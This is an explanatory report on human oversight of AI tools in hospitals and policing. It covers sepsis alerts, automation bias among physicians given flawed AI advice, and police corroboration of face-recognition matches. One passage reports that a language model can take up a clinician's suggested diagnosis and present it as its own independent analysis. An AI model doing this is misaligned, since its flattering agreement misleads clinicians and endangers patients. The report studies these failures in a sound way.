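The Epic Sepsis Model is part of medical record software that serves 54% of US patients. It updates each hospital patient's risk every 20 minutes. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment. Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

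The likely explanation is that the software had learned to recognise when doctors already suspected sepsis. An order for a blood culture is a strong clue that a patient may have sepsis, but the doctor who placed the order already knows that. If an alert then sounds and the doctor confirms it, the agreement adds no evidence.

Researchers also measured the model's timing at two county emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Of the patients with alerts, 31% had sepsis at some point, but the PPV was only 7.6% for sepsis within six hours. A doctor who checked immediately and found nothing would therefore usually have been right at the time, but sometimes wrong by the next day. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the warnings gave no advance notice.

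The researchers found that 3,180 sepsis cases, or 59% of the total, occurred in visits without an alert. A rule for confirming alerts would not have helped in these cases.

Mirugwe writes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue and workload. The figure is second-hand and Mirugwe does not define an acknowledgement, so it is not strictly comparable with the 89% for TREWS. Still, we would expect such a difference from the cry-wolf experiments. At a PPV of 7.6%, a clinician has to review about 13 alerts to find one patient who will have sepsis within the next six hours. TREWS also differed in its data, staff training and hospital support, so accuracy may explain only part of the gap.

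Epic has since replaced the model. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* reports that researchers tested the new version at several hospitals and found that it was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but that its performance varied markedly between hospitals. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figures to work out how much checking its own alerts need.

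### Whether the alerts help patients

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing patients whose alerts were answered with patients whose alerts were not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two such trials. In one, which included 598 emergency department patients with sepsis, a warning in the electronic record also automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month (24.1 compared with 22.5). Notifying the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the warning itself.

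In a trial of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Both results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they don't measure how many people without it received antibiotics because of a false alert, which is the harm a good check should prevent.

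In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) argues that hospitals should judge alerts by whether they change care safely, not by accuracy alone. He cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. That figure is an average across many kinds of alert.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* found lower antibiotic use than expected with the Epic model. The study compared 86,884 hospital stays before clinicians could see the model's output with 14,254 in the four months afterwards, and estimated what would have happened without the model. Antibiotic use was 43.5% against an expected 47.0%, and mortality was 1.21% against an expected 1.82%. The size of the mortality difference is a reason for doubt, because an alert for one condition would have had to prevent a third of all expected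 deaths in the hospital. Recorded sepsis also fell in the same months, so the later patients may have been less ill.

Researchers in Korea introduced an alert that predicts cardiac arrest to the general wards of different hospitals in turn. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 22% lower with the system. If the alerts saved lives by prompting staff to act, we would also expect faster treatment. Patients with alerts did get intensive care about 16 hours sooner and stronger antibiotics about 2.6 hours sooner, but chance could explain both differences. The system may have helped patients, but it is unclear how much of any benefit came from staff checking and acting on the alerts.

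### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can test whether doctors catch AI errors by inserting errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, ordinary reference material, both or neither. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT advice on three of the six cases.

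Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, or 37 points.

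About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They didn't have to follow it and were free to look up the evidence. Lower scores don't show whether they failed to check the evidence or checked it and still believed the AI. The remedy depends on which happened, because more time might help someone who didn't check, but not someone who found the right evidence and discounted it.

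In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists had the image in front of them, so failing to look was not the problem. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even moderately experienced radiologists rated only 25% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 81% when it was right. Many must have looked at the image and seen what the AI had led them to expect.

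*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users were more likely to follow an AI system as its output became harder to verify. The review also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice.

### When doctors caught the errors

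A trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue had a far more encouraging result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 readings that pathologists made with the system's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 of those cases met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is one in ten of the wrong predictions and about one in 440 of all readings.

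The one-in-ten figure makes the pathologists look slightly more resistant than they were, because they may have got some of the 120 cases wrong anyway. Even so, it is far from the mammogram result. One possible reason is that these were the system's own mistakes, not ones planted by researchers. A real mistake may look odd to an expert, or may occur on a slide so unclear that the expert is already being careful. The pathologists also met an error about once in 44 readings, while the radiologists met one in every three or four. Going by experiments on complacency, the more reliable system should have made its users more careless, so reliability alone can't explain the difference.

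Cardiologists also caught most of the errors in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details. Some were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. One was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. The cardiologists could quickly check such a statement against the report and get a definite answer. Assessments contained fewer errors overall with their oversight.

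When the cardiologists asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself. That is useful for fixing a mistake the doctor has already found, but it is poor evidence that the doctor is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a language model can take up a clinician's opinion and present it as independent analysis. A doctor who types "could this be pneumonia?" and gets the answer "yes" may only be getting their own suggestion back. To get a useful second opinion, they would do better to give the model the findings without their own diagnosis.

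### Showing the sources

Many medical AI tools now cite sources so that doctors can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They had to rate whether each passage supported the answer, and then decided whether to change their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences, so the check was about as easy as they could make it.

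The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No comparison group got only a second look at the question, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

The harm came mostly from sources that seemed to support a wrong answer. The next table covers only decisions in which just one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first.

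| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Switched in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | Kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

When no source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians rarely followed its wrong advice, but they also rejected two-thirds of its correct advice. When a source did seem to support the answer, they accepted most of both. The figures for wrong advice cover only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing, so the true percentages could be quite different.

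The study's data can also be used to evaluate reading the sources as a test, like a fingerstick. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them judged that the sources supported CORA's answer, it was right 93% of the time, and when they did not, it was still right 66% of the time. Those percentages imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers and that checking the sources would have missed 11 of them because they appeared to have support.

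CORA's sources came from the same search that produced its answer, so reading them was not an independent check like a fingerstick. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug and still not settle which treatment this patient needs. Chanda and colleagues blame the display more than the physicians, because the citations made wrong answers look well founded. But the physicians' task was to judge whether the text supported the answer, and by the researchers' own reasoning no source could truly support a wrong one, so the physicians must also have misjudged the sources.

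### Other remedies

One common proposal is to make doctors commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. The physicians using CORA did this on every question, but still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing first made the physicians more resistant to its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial that compared the two orders. Doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second. But the doctors and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone, so the doctors were not reliably catching its errors.

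Doctors who write down their own answer first also leave a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them. Chanda and colleagues needed that record to count the right answers that physicians abandoned. A hospital could use such records to find out how often its own AI tool misleads people.

Explanations have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats of explanation with radiologists and other physicians. Doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. A list of possible diagnoses helped much less. Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor something specific to disagree with, such as a claim that a shadow has a sharp edge when it does not.

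By contrast, *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. DHInsights describes research on skin lesions in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, particularly among people without medical training, who were easily swayed by confident-sounding text. These findings are compatible because an explanation helps people who know enough to find the mistake in it but persuades those who don't.

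There is less evidence about showing uncertainty. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an AI system could warn the doctor when its search has found little, or mark whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, but they tested neither idea. Such warnings might help, since physicians in their study resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers when the evidence looked weak. But they would also lead physicians to reject correct answers, as happened in 33 of 50 cases. Graded alarms brought no clear benefit in the laboratory.

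General training in AI was not enough to protect the physicians in Pakistan, but everyone in the trial had it, so they might have done even worse without it. Most tests of remedies also leave out the time that checking takes. In one trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, which on a busy ward leaves less time for other patients.

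## Whether police corroborate face-recognition matches

Many US police departments have a rule for face recognition much like the fingerstick rule. Officers may use a software match as a lead, but they must find independent evidence before arresting anyone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested people without any such evidence. In several wrongful arrests, police checked the match by showing the suspect's photo to a witness. The software had picked that person for looking like the culprit, so the witness was likely to make the same mistake.

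### How a search can find the wrong person

An officer starts with a probe image, often a frame from a security camera. The software compares it with the photos in a database, usually mug shots, and returns the most similar ones as candidates. An examiner or detective then picks one candidate, or none.

The St. Louis database holds more than 250,000 mug shots. If the software mistakes only one stranger in 100,000 for the person in the probe image, each search will still return two or three innocent people on average. Most candidates will therefore be wrong even if the culprit is among them, and all will be wrong if the culprit has no mug shot. For the same reason, most low-glucose alarms are false on a ward where few patients develop low glucose.

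A large database also makes mistakes harder to spot, because the closest lookalike among 250,000 strangers will usually resemble the culprit far more than the closest among 100.

In laboratory tests with clear photos, face-recognition software is nearly perfect. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Washington Post that nobody had independently tested it the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as White men. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the most accurate programs showed very small differences between groups in later tests.

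### What the policies require

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) calls a candidate a "possible match" only after an investigator has compared the faces and looked into the person's background, and a supervisor has reviewed the result. Under the NYPD patrol guide, the match is still an "investigative lead only", and the assigned investigator must find corroborating information. The department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), states that the process alone does not justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant.

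Detroit has stricter rules, which it agreed to when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a man its officers had wrongly arrested. The settlement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). After a search, Detroit police must take these steps:

1. Two examiners and a supervisor sign off on the lead.
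2. Before showing a witness a photo lineup, in which the suspect's picture appears among pictures of other people, a supervisor makes sure that other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime.
3. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time. None of them may come from the face-recognition search.
4. Investigators find further independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA. A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest.
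5. Two commanding officers approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

The report on each lead must also describe any flaws in the probe image and warn that the result is always false if the suspect's photo is not in the database.

Maryland law similarly requires "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, has urged the state police to specify that a photo lineup does not count as such evidence.

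### Checks that repeat the software's mistake

A fingerstick is an independent check on a glucose alarm, but a review of a face match is not, because the second examiner or supervisor looks at the same two pictures that the software compared. The reviewer may notice a scar or a differently shaped ear, but a blurry probe image can mislead the reviewer too.

A trained examiner failed to catch the mistake in the Williams case. Jennifer Coulson, who worked for the state of Michigan, picked Williams out of hundreds of candidates and later testified that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and the way his facial hair grew. The Washington Post also cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners, whose job is to check the computer's suggestions, showed automation bias. They were more likely to make a false match with a print at the top of the computer's list.

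A witness who saw the crime has some information the software lacks, but a lineup may not draw on much of it. When a witness is shown a close lookalike, "of course they're going to pick him," says Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes.

Some invented figures show how much this weakens the check. Suppose the match has a 50% chance of being right, and the witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent close lookalike 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 55%.

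Detroit's ban on using the matched photo in a lineup solves only part of the problem, because a different photo of the same person would still look like the culprit. The requirement for other evidence before the lineup does more, because police must then have a reason to suspect the person that doesn't depend on appearance.

### What police checked before wrongful arrests

Prosecutors or courts dropped the charges in all six cases in the next table. The account of the detective's conduct in the sixth case comes from a lawsuit still in progress.

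| Case | Check the rules required | Check police made | Was it independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | No rule specific to face recognition when police ran the search | Photo lineup shown to an employee who had seen only the video | No |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Evidence beyond the match | Photo lineup that included the matched photo | No |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis, 2021 | Match could not be the sole basis for a decision | Photo lineup in which a detective steered the victim | No |
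| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Not reported | DNA and fingerprints from the scene | Yes, but police arrested him despite the result |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, 2024 | Not reported | No check of bank records or the time of the transaction | No check |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Evidence beyond the match | None, according to his lawsuit | No check |

Detroit had no face-recognition policy when police ran the search that led them to Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), police say officers were following general rules on technology, identification and arrests when they arrested him. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the employee who picked Williams from the lineup had not been present at the theft and was trying to identify a man in the surveillance video. The lineup therefore added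 almost nothing to the software's match, because the employee was comparing photos with the footage, much as the software had.

Detroit had barred arrests based solely on a face-recognition match for more than three years when police arrested Woodruff. Police had shown the carjacking victim a lineup containing the photo that the software had matched. The police chief, James White, said this broke department policy and compared it to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup". Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant. According to Biometric Update, the detective knew this but did not go back to ask them about it. Asking would have taken minutes and provided a check that did not depend on her face.

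Gatlin's case shows how police can make an uncertain witness appear to confirm a match. The victim of an assault on a train platform had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then asked him to picture the men in a stocking cap. When he chose Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. After watching a video of the lineup, a judge barred prosecutors from using the identification, and they dropped the charges.

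Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, relied on a face-recognition match when they arrested Parks for robbery, even though they already had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. A rule that only requires officers to check a match would not prevent such an arrest. They also need a rule for what to do when the check contradicts the match, just as nurses need one for when the meter and the sensor disagree.

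The software identified Vernau correctly. He had been at the bank on the day of a check fraud, cashing a legitimate check for $1,500, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Confirming that he was the man in the video would have made the case against him look stronger. To find the error, police needed to check whether the man in the video had committed the fraud, which they could have done using the time stamp. The hospital meters that could assign a correct glucose result to the wrong patient posed a similar problem.

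People who know a suspect should be better witnesses than strangers, but police can influence them too. Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer over an assault on a bus driver, and a probation officer identified him under pressure from police. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer, who then retracted the identification.

Ruling on Osorio's lawsuit in November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to grant the detective the legal immunity that often protects officials from such suits, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio says his local police department's policy treated matches only as leads. If he wins, officers who don't corroborate a match could face more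 than internal discipline.

Similar complaints have continued. US marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroboration (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness. He told reporters that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police wanted was 5 feet 6.

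### The case for the tool

Police argue that face recognition gives them leads in cases where they would otherwise have none. The NYPD says it has used the software since 2011 to identify suspects in robberies, shootings and other crimes. Michigan's state police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive.

In the investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which led to more than 1,200 convictions, federal investigators corroborated face-recognition matches with phone-location data and social media posts. A phone's location does not depend on what its owner looks like, so it is an independent check on a match.

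The rule therefore lets police keep most of the benefit. If they look for other evidence and find that the match was wrong, they have lost some time, and an innocent person has been investigated but not jailed. Checking a match is also easier to justify than checking many glucose alarms, because eating in response to a false low alarm usually does little harm, while a false arrest can put someone in jail for months. Delay also often matters less. Police arrested Gatlin about eight months after the assault, so another week of investigation would have made little difference. Waiting is more dangerous when a suspect is likely to attack someone else soon.

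### How often police follow the rule

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty supplied records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23, spread across 12 states, had made arrests without independent evidence, and most of these arrests broke the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

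The figure of 15 in 23 counts departments, not arrests, so a department that broke the rule once counts the same as one that broke it 100 times. The departments that supplied usable records may also not be typical. Police who made an arrest without corroboration may still have had the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, where Osorio was arrested, reporters found four such arrests. One person had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying suspects.

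FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* quotes an NYPD spokesperson as saying that nobody had ever been arrested on a match alone. In the same report, the researcher Clare Garvie describes NYPD officers texting a match to a witness and asking, "Is this the guy?" Both statements could be true, because a witness who says yes gives police more than a match alone, but not independent evidence.

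New York's inspector general for the police reported on 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complied with a city law on disclosing its surveillance technology but had weaknesses in its face-recognition procedures, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a second-hand account from a company that sells face-comparison software, says that one NYPD unit carried out about 26,000 face analyses in 2025, and that the Intelligence Division ran about 8,700 searches without the required supervisor review. CaraComp calls this about a third of searches but does not make clear whose searches it is counting. Skipping the review also differs from skipping corroboration, because a detective might have found good evidence after an unreviewed search, or arrested someone on a reviewed match alone.

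Detroit police now have far fewer matches to check. They ran 115 face-recognition searches in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and BridgeDetroit reports that only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to its stricter rules. Officers may have stopped running searches that were unlikely to help, or some that would have solved crimes. We can't tell which, because the department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions followed its searches. One lead in a year is also too few to show whether officers follow the new rules.

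### What the wrongful arrests cannot show

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts at least 14 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the US after a false match. The true number is probably higher. An earlier Washington Post investigation, summarised in beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it. Some innocent people may also plead guilty. Williams's lawyer told Fortune (2024) that people often face strong pressure to do so after a match and a lineup identification.

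Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give the error rate. New York's Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests in five years. Comparing those seven with roughly 26,000 analyses a year would understate the error rate, because many searches produce no match, many matches lead to no arrest, and Legal Aid sees only some of the people police arrest. A useful rate would compare wrongful arrests with all arrests that followed a match, and would separate arrests with independent evidence from those without.

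Detroit's settlement required an audit that could supply part of this. Auditors had to search the department's log from February 2017 to August 2023 for every arrest or warrant that followed a face-recognition lead. For each one, they had to record whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence police had, and notify prosecutors if there was none. The department says the audit is finished, but when BridgeDetroit asked for a summary of the findings, a spokesperson could not immediately provide one.
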